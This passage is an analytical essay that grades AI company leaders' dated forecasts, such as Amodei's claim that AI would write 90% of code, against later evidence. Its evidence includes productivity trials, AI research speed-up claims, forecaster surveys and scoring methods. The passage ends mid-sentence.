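At a Council on Foreign Relations event in Washington on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was asked what AI would do to jobs. He replied that AI was making the most progress in programming. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

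The deadline for AI to write 90% of code was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the deadline for essentially all code was 10 March 2026. Amodei forecast the 90% figure, but said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by the later date.

Amodei immediately listed what programmers would still do, such as deciding on the overall design, making new code work with other people's and judging whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had to do this work, and to take over the remaining "little islands" of human work only later. So he did not forecast that 90% of programmers' work would disappear within six months, though many people understood him that way.

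He also didn't say whose code he meant. The question was about jobs in general and his answer was about programming in general, so the natural reading is that he meant all code everywhere. His later statements were about Anthropic. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Salesforce's CEO, Marc Benioff, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

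Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, didn't believe the claim. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written that October, he estimated that AI was writing around 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code on a minority of teams, and more like 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted everything useful, including scripts run once and thrown away, but he doubted that most listeners would understand the claim that way.

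Greenblatt based his figure partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers couldn't check it either. But he did guess that the forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026.

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI had been writing 100% of his code for over two months. Some headlines applied this figure to the whole company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company-wide share was 70% to 90%.

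Anthropic later published a measurement in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had been saying 90% or more because they were including scripts and experimental code. The footnote also describes the 80% figure as conservative, because the company's system for crediting lines to Claude has gaps and because ordinary software automatically generated some of the other lines.

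Another of Anthropic's figures suggests that the true share was higher. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If that engineer typed no more code by hand than before, at least seven-eighths of the merged code, or 87.5%, came from Claude or automatic tools.

There is less evidence about the rest of the industry, but it is clear enough. AI generated 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google, which builds frontier models and has good reason to use them, was at about half when Amodei's six months ended. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, only 47% of developers said they used AI tools every day.

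The grade depends on the reading, as the table shows.

| Whose code | 90% by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | False | False |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Probably false; Greenblatt's estimate was about 50% | False, though the share passed 80% by May |
| All code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Possibly true; nobody has published a count | Close, if the leaders' "90% or more" is right |
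| Code on some Anthropic teams | True | True for some programmers, such as Cherny |

For merged code at Anthropic, the 90% forecast probably came true, or nearly did, in the spring of 2026, about eight months late and within Greenblatt's range. Amodei was wrong about the date and slow to say so, but he was much closer than anyone who saw AI's share of code in the low single digits in early 2025 and expected slow growth. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, as TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* recalls. That forecast now looks too cautious for companies like Anthropic.

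In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei himself played down the 90% figure. He said that AI was writing that share of the code at Anthropic and for many of its customers, but that this was a very weak criterion, a long way from AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks. He estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

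### Why a share of code is not a speed

Looking at how programmers spend their hours helps explain that gap. Suppose a programmer needs ten hours to add a feature to a program. If AI writes 90% of the lines, the hours might change like this.

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to build and design it | 3 | 3 |
| Write the code | 4 | 1 |
| Test it and fix mistakes | 2 | 2 |
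| Review it | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

The programmer uses the one hour left for writing to instruct the AI and write the last 10% of the lines. Review takes longer because somebody still has to understand the code, most of which no person wrote. The programmer now finishes a feature in eight hours instead of ten, so output rises by 25%.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

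speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

In this example, writing code is 40% of the work and becomes four times as fast, so the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 1.43. The extra hour of review reduces it to 1.25. Even if the AI wrote all the code instantly and review took no longer than before, six of the original ten hours would remain, so the speed-up could be at most 10/6, or 1.67.

Counting lines of code makes the gain look much larger. AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be, so suppose each feature takes 1,000 lines instead of the 500 the programmer would have written. In a 40-hour week, the programmer used to finish four features, totaling 2,000 lines, and now finishes five, totaling 5,000. The number of lines has risen 2.5-fold, while the number of features, which are what customers pay for, has risen by a quarter.

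The hours in the example are invented, and a company where programmers spend most of their time typing would gain more. But Anthropic describes the same pattern. It calls the eightfold rise in lines per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. If people can safely hand over more of the reviewing, the ceiling in the example will rise.

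Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader of his post was surprised and expected at least a fourfold gain, reasoning that good companies don't merge bad code. But good code can still have little value. For example, an engineer might ask AI for a polished page to display test results when a plain table would have been enough.

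In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic lists it among the work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so although the fixes have value, it would be wrong to say they saved four years.

Companies can also raise the share of code written with AI by setting targets. According to internal documents cited by TechSpot, Meta aimed to have AI agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Such a target gives programmers a reason to use an agent even when writing the code themselves would be quicker.

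Google DeepMind has published some figures on a separate measure, how much people steer the AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI did roughly three quarters or more of the work in 91% of the lab's code changes in September 2026, up from 44% in April. Yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If both figures cover the same changes, at least 79% of them were mostly AI's work but still needed people's help.

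The 88% is also easy to misread. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that a change counts as autonomous if people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, so the 88% are changes that took three or more. A programmer who typed three one-line corrections over an afternoon would put the change in that group, whether the agent had saved ten minutes or a week. Critics of the industry like this number because it sounds as though people still do most of the work, but it doesn't measure how long people spent instructing the AI.

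### What happened when researchers used a stopwatch

The obvious way to measure the time AI saves is to decide at random whether programmers can use it on a task, then time them. Google did this in 2024 with its own engineers, who all had to build the same logging service. DX's *How much does AI impact development speed?* reports average times of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for experience and other differences between engineers, the researchers estimated a gain in speed of about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

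In METR's trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's best models of early 2025.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The tasks instead took them 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. A task that takes two hours without AI would have taken them about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but they would have thought it took about 1 hour 36 minutes.

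METR's trial and Google's don't really contradict each other. METR's developers knew their projects extremely well, so the AI could add little to their knowledge, and the projects were large and had high standards that the AI's code often didn't meet. Google's engineers were building something new to a fixed specification, and an assistant ought to help more with that kind of work.

People still quote the 19% slowdown, but it is out of date. It comes from 16 developers using early-2025 models, before agents could work for hours alone. METR began a second trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. With AI, developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time (38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

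METR thought the true gain was probably larger, since 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It has since turned to other methods, including its October 2026 assessment at Anthropic.

The more lasting result of the 2025 trial is the gap between the developers' estimates of their speed and their measured speed. Executives often base claims about productivity on employees' impressions. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic cites METR's research and says it expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In METR's trial, the developers' estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.8). An error of that size would reduce the fourfold estimate to about 2.7, though the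 error may not be the same for different people using much better models.

### From faster programming to faster research

Programming is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results, and the experiments need chips that are in short supply.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on people's work and 50 on waiting for training runs. If people become 1.25 times as fast, their part shrinks to 40 days and the project takes 90, a speed-up of 1.11. If they become four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff believe they are, the project takes 62.5 days, a speed-up of 1.6. So the staff's estimate of fourfold output and METR's estimate of about twofold progress at the same company (with a range from 1.3 to 3) could both be roughly right. The speed-up could be larger than in this example, because people with more time might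 choose better experiments.

AI is already very good at some parts of research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But Anthropic warns that these results don't mean real training would speed up by the same amount, because they depend heavily on how slow the starting code is, and engineers have already made the easy improvements to real training code.

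In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

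Judgment about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher was about to make a mistake, showed its models everything up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate judge model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Those choices were all mistakes, so they were fairly easy to improve on. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was a strong one, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

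I expect a lab with tools like these to finish routine experiments much faster, but to choose its main research directions about as well as before.

### The statements of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), where "end-to-end" means the whole process from an idea to a better model. It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organisation. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that, according to the model's documentation, it has not reached Google's danger thresholds for either automating or accelerating machine learning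 research.

Seven weeks later, the head of the same lab seemed to take a different view. In an interview with the Financial Times published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress and its faster releases. Here the term meant AI systems that help researchers design, tune and debug the next models, though it can also mean an AI that designs its own successor without people. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. The Arabic edition of the interview, by Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, has a much stronger headline, which means "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves".

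Some of this can be reconciled. If improvements get harder to find every year, AI could be a major reason progress has kept its old pace, and the index would still show a steady line. Companies can also release models faster without speeding up research. Google released four Gemini 4 models in 36 days, each with a different balance of speed and depth, and a company can do that by automating tests and paperwork for models that share most of their development. Timing may matter too. The share of changes written mostly by AI doubled between April and September, so much of the research behind Argon probably happened before the tools were in heavy use.

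The explanations for Argon are harder to reconcile. The report credits computing power and organisation for the model's unusually good score, while Kavukcuoglu credits AI for the progress of the series that Argon began. Perhaps all of these contributed, but neither source gives a figure for how much each one did. The report deserves more weight because its writers had to set out evidence for a specific finding, whereas a chief executive in an interview can call something "major" without saying compared with what.

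OpenAI's statement that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, is too vague to grade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. That can be true even if Google sees no speedup at its own lab, because the companies have different models and use them differently (some Google DeepMind teams are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code). The difference may also be smaller than it sounds, since METR's range for Anthropic starts at a speedup of 1.3 times, and a lab that had sped up by that much might find no significant change in its own noisy index.

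Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents doubles about every month. This is the most dramatic of the figures but the weakest evidence about research speed, because it measures an input. Monthly doubling is growth of 4,096× a year, and nobody thinks OpenAI's research is speeding up at anything like that rate. The trend also can't last, since agents that used 1% of a company's computing power would need all of it within seven months if their share doubled monthly. The trend does show that researchers find the agents worth using, and that any spring 2026 estimate of the speed-up is probably out of date.

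### What would decide it

In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They describe two views of AI's growing role in AI research. Some people see it as evidence that full automation is coming, and others as an ordinary extension of the software tools programmers have always used. A high share of AI-written code fits both views. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for a chip, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers moved on to other work.

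The two views imply different rates of research progress, and outsiders might be able to detect the difference. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3× a year, with a range of 2× to 6×. If AI doubled the speed of this research, two years' progress would take one year, and algorithms would improve 9× a year (3 × 3). That is well outside Epoch AI's range, so independent researchers should notice it within a year or two, provided that companies disclose how much compute they use to train their models. If AI made the research only 1.3 times as fast, algorithms would improve about 4.2× a year, which nobody could distinguish from the present uncertainty.

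The companies could find out sooner, because they know how many hours their staff spend on each merged change, how many of those changes they later undo, and how long a research question takes to go from proposal to answer. A randomized trial would give them better evidence. Since asking researchers to work without AI no longer seems realistic, a company could give a new model to a random half of its teams a few weeks before the rest and compare how many planned experiments each half finishes. This would measure the gain from one model to the next, but the period would be too short to show whether the extra experiments led to a better model.

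## How have the leaders' dated forecasts turned out?

By December 2026, seven well-known forecasts about AI's abilities had either come true or passed their deadlines. Six came from current industry leaders and one from Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011. His forecast, about mathematics, was unusually accurate.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
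| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human", "probably" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Missed for most companies; true of some software companies by spring 2026 |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that can work as a mid-level engineer, "probably" | End of 2025 | Missed; partly true by November 2026 |
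| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; roughly true of code merged at Anthropic about eight months late |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI systems that reach new insights, "likely" | End of 2026 | Met by May 2026 |
| Schmidt, July 2025 | AI solves important open problems in mathematics | Unclear | Happened by September 2026 |
| Altman, October 2025 | An "intern-level" AI research assistant, "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |

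Musk made his forecast in a live interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) gave the deadline as the end of 2025. But BusinessLIVE (2024) quoted Musk as saying in the same interview that AGI was "probably next year, within two years", which would give him until April 2026. He was wrong on both dates. At the end of 2025, the model with the longest measured time horizon had only a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours.

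In April 2024, Musk's deadline was 21 months away. In August 2026, he posted that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027, which was 16 months away. The deadline had come only five months closer in 29 months. Three weeks later, he allowed until 2028 at the latest, according to *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026). That is up to 27 months away, further off than in 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because the August forecast leaves out physical work but requires superhuman ability at everything else.

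Altman's forecast about agents is harder to grade. He wrote that in 2025 "we may see" the first agents join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies." In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport argues that this didn't happen. He recalls that Kevin Weil of OpenAI had said ChatGPT would soon do things like fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms for people. Agents did better at programming. By the spring of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. That is a material change in output even after allowing for padding, but it came a few months late and at a company that builds the agents.

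Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI in 2025 that could act as a mid-level engineer. Mid-level engineers run projects that last weeks, and no model could do that by the end of 2025. In November 2026, METR's new tests showed models finishing tasks of about a working week, though only when the instructions were clear and a program could check the result.

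Altman did better with his later forecasts. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected systems in 2026 that could discover novel insights, according to a summary in the newsletter equitymoonshot. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 fulfilled that forecast on any reasonable reading.

In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. The company announced in early September 2026 that it had succeeded (Chen, 2026), and on 29 September Altman told developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ammon News, 2026).

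OpenAI supplied both this definition and the verdict, and didn't specify how often the system has to succeed. METR's results for week-long tasks make the claim believable, but by Naam's figures, OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time only on real internal tasks of up to about 12 minutes. A manager would expect a human intern to complete a three-day task more reliably than that suggests. The forecast still deserves to count as a hit, because the dates matched and the definition fairly describes an intern's work.

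### Forecasts still open

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI performs at human level on most professional tasks | February to August 2027 |
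| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 |
| Altman, October 2025 | "A legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 |
| Huang, March 2024 | AI that passes every human test | March 2029 |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI, "probably" in three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
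| Altman, September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 |

Amodei's January 2026 forecast will be the first to reach its deadline. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* reports that other executives on the same panel in Davos called the timeline unrealistic. Whether it proves correct will depend on what "most of the work" means. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, but people there still choose what to build and guide most of the changes.

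Anthropic's forecast has a clearer definition than most. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition from the company's advice to the US government, under which the AI should match Nobel winners in fields including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Redwood Research was skeptical of the forecast, and thinks Anthropic is the only AI company with an official date for AGI. The forecast looks good in mathematics but much weaker in work where researchers have to choose a question and wait months to learn whether they chose well. METR's November tests also showed models doing badly at open-ended work. On that evidence, Anthropic will probably miss its date for most disciplines and meet it for one or two.

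Amodei used a different standard at Davos in January 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying "we will have" AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. He said this without hedging, so the forecast will be easy to mark wrong if 2027 ends without such a system. The standard is broader than the Nobel one because it covers almost all things, but it's also lower, because an AI could beat almost all humans in a field without matching its Nobel winners.

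Altman's forecast for 2030 may already have come true. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying he would be "very surprised" if, by then, models couldn't do things "that we ourselves cannot do". A model that solves a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades arguably does this. If so, Altman was too cautious by more than three years.

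### Were other forecasters any better?

We can learn little about a forecaster's skill from a missed date unless we know how others did on similar questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and concluded that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. AI experts, the general public, and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) all expected slower progress than occurred.

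Much of Todd's evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he joined in August 2025. LEAP collects formal forecasts about AI from specialists, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
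| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

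LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

The last row contains the largest error. It concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would take about 29 years to solve one. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Todd did little better, having given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

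According to Todd, Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted this. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy". One correct forecast doesn't show that Schmidt is a good forecaster in general, but nearly all specialists got this one wrong.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong way. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, steady progress might double it from 10% to 20% later, whereas he had tended to expect another two points. (Scores have to level off near 100%, so this works only in the lower part of the scale.)

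"Almost everyone" is an overstatement, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another survey, which asked people to predict benchmark results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on two tests of programming and research engineering. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

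These forecasters had the advantage of predicting one year ahead and knowing that o3 had already scored about 24% on FrontierMath. Their errors on OSWorld and Cybench were both in the direction Todd describes. But people who followed the field closely could make good one-year forecasts without running an AI company.

Cautious forecasts were also accurate on economic questions. Most of the forecasters Todd discusses expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's own forecast that the frontier companies would reach revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The forecasters who underestimated AI did so mainly on test scores, revenue and mathematics.

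### Decades of disagreement about AGI

Longer-range forecasts differ far more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and to use 7% of US electricity. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than the lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. On a simple scorecard, that forecast counts as correct because the experts thought the event more likely than not and it happened, but it happened more than 13 years before their deadline.

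Musk keeps moving his dates later, while surveys of AI researchers have moved earlier, so the gap between them is shrinking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, describes a survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That is 13 years earlier than the date from the previous year's survey.

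The forecasts in the same survey depend heavily on the definition. The median for automating all human labor was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 median for machines outperforming people. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires companies to use the technology, not just that it exist. Even with a fixed definition, framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

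Amodei's 2027 and the survey's 2047 are dates for different milestones, so not all of the 20-year gap between them is disagreement. Amodei's standard is AI that is better than "almost all humans at almost all things", and the survey's is AI that is better than people at every task. A system could meet the first standard years before the second. Some disagreement would remain even if both used the same standard. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who use the same definition and see the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

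### Marcus's case against the leaders

Marcus examined Musk's record in September 2026 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Todd. He compared Musk's forecasts from April 2024 and August 2026 and argued that Musk had simply replaced 2025 with 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast and says Musk never replied. He also reports that AI has solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he set out in late 2024 in a discussion with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

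Marcus is right about Musk, who moved the date by two years without explaining what had gone wrong the first time. But this is weak evidence about other leaders. Marcus says the problem isn't limited to Musk, yet his main example from Altman is a change of mind about superintelligence that involved no deadline. His case would have been weaker if he had used Altman's forecasts about novel insights and the research intern, because both came true.

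The ten challenges are also less decisive than they sound. Marcus set some at the level of ordinary people and others, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy novel, at the level of exceptional ones. A system could do most office work well and still fail every challenge that requires exceptional talent. The deadline is the end of 2027, and so far Marcus himself has judged the progress. His point that machines still make things up is stronger, because an assistant that sometimes invents facts is hard to trust with ordinary work too.

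Todd's comparison has problems too. He examined 18 months of unusually fast progress, which favors anyone who tends to predict early dates. Equally optimistic forecasts would have looked much less accurate from March 2023 to May 2024, when the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index hardly rose. Most of his measures also come from programming and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest.

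His rule for adjusting leaders' dates also becomes very loose over longer periods. If six months means six to eighteen, any period could be up to three times as long as stated. Musk's forecast for 2025, made in April 2024, allowed 21 months. The rule would extend that to 63, so the forecast would still fit if it came true in July 2029. Amodei's January 2025 statement about the end of 2027 would stretch to late 2033, so an error described as "only a little" over six months could grow to almost six years.

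Marcus's and Todd's accounts are mostly compatible. Marcus describes one leader's forecasts about general intelligence, which have failed so far. Todd describes a broader record of near-term progress, where the leaders were often more accurate than the alternatives. Neither account shows that leaders can predict when AGI will arrive.

### What public scorecards leave out

Several websites now grade AI forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts in early September. Five had been settled, and only one of those was a hit. The site links every verdict to dated evidence and, as a check, has two AI models judge the forecasts without seeing its verdicts.

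These precautions help with grading the predictions but not with selecting them. The site says it logs "the loudest public predictions", and a prediction usually attracts attention by being extreme. A forecast of moderate improvement over the next year is less likely to make the news and less likely to be wrong. Only three of the five settled forecasts came from leaders of AI companies (Musk, Altman and Amodei), and all three count as misses. Adding Altman's forecasts about new insights and the research intern would change the leaders' record from zero correct out of three to two out of five.

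The only hit came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The remaining miss came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that it was obvious that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. AI Forecast Ledger instead graded the forecast on whether AI had displaced radiologists, and marked it wrong because their number had grown from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether the software read scans better than they did.

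Another site, Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, counts one mistake twice. It lists Musk's December 2023 forecast that AGI, meaning AI smarter than any single human, would arrive by 2025, and then his April 2024 forecast that such AI would arrive by the end of 2025. It also marks Altman wrong for saying in 2023 that AGI "could be" achieved by 2025, though it notes that the language was equivocal.

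Careless reporting can attribute forecasts to leaders who never made them. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in the next sentence that agents might join the workforce that year. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* combined these statements into one forecast. A grader who relied on the headline would record a clear failure about superintelligence, which neither sentence mentions.

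Critics' claims need the same scrutiny, because checking only leaders' forecasts would make the critics look more accurate than they are. In November 2024, Ed Zitron, a writer who is very skeptical of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked this against Meta's accounts. The company's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

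*2025 in AI predictions* is a useful alternative because it collects dated forecasts from many people, including some little known outside the field. One contributor guessed that AI would probably be improving its own algorithms without people by December 2026. It also includes Marcus's prediction that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo". A grader could compare leaders, critics and outsiders by scoring every entry with a clear deadline, rather than choosing the famous examples.

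### How to score a forecast fairly

A forecast's wording has to be fixed before anyone knows the result. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with an event, a threshold and a deadline. The following year's edition grades them without changing the original wording. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, for a hit rate of 48%. The report counts every prediction, so readers can see the failures too. Its weakness is that it grades its own predictions, and it advises readers to be suspicious of the partial marks. In the latest round, only 2 of 10 predictions were full hits and 5 were partly right.

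A bet can also make a forecast's wording precise, because both sides have to agree on what would settle it. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over his views on AGI. Two years later, after the investor Damion Hankejh raised the stakes, Marcus published a larger offer in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk had also said that the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years, but Marcus left this claim out of the bet because he didn't know what it meant. Agreeing on terms would have shown what Musk meant by "smarter", though refusing a bet isn't evidence that a forecast is wrong.

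Hedged forecasts should get partial credit and partial blame. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The leaders rarely give probabilities, so a grader has to assume some. Suppose "probably", "likely" and "I think we'll be there" mean 70%, while "may" and "plausible" mean 40%. Musk's miss then scores 0.49 and Altman's miss on agents only 0.16. But Altman also gets 0.36 for the research intern, which is worse than if he had said 50%, because he was right and had sounded doubtful.

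The six settled forecasts from current leaders have an average score of 0.35, which is worse than the leaders would have scored by saying 50% every time. Six forecasts are too few to measure anyone's skill, and the result depends on how we interpret the hedges, but it does suggest that the leaders' deadlines deserve less confidence than their wording implies.

A comparison with a simple trend line shows whether a forecaster knew anything beyond what was already public. In early 2025, anyone could have extended METR's seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes to the end of the year, ten months after the model's release:

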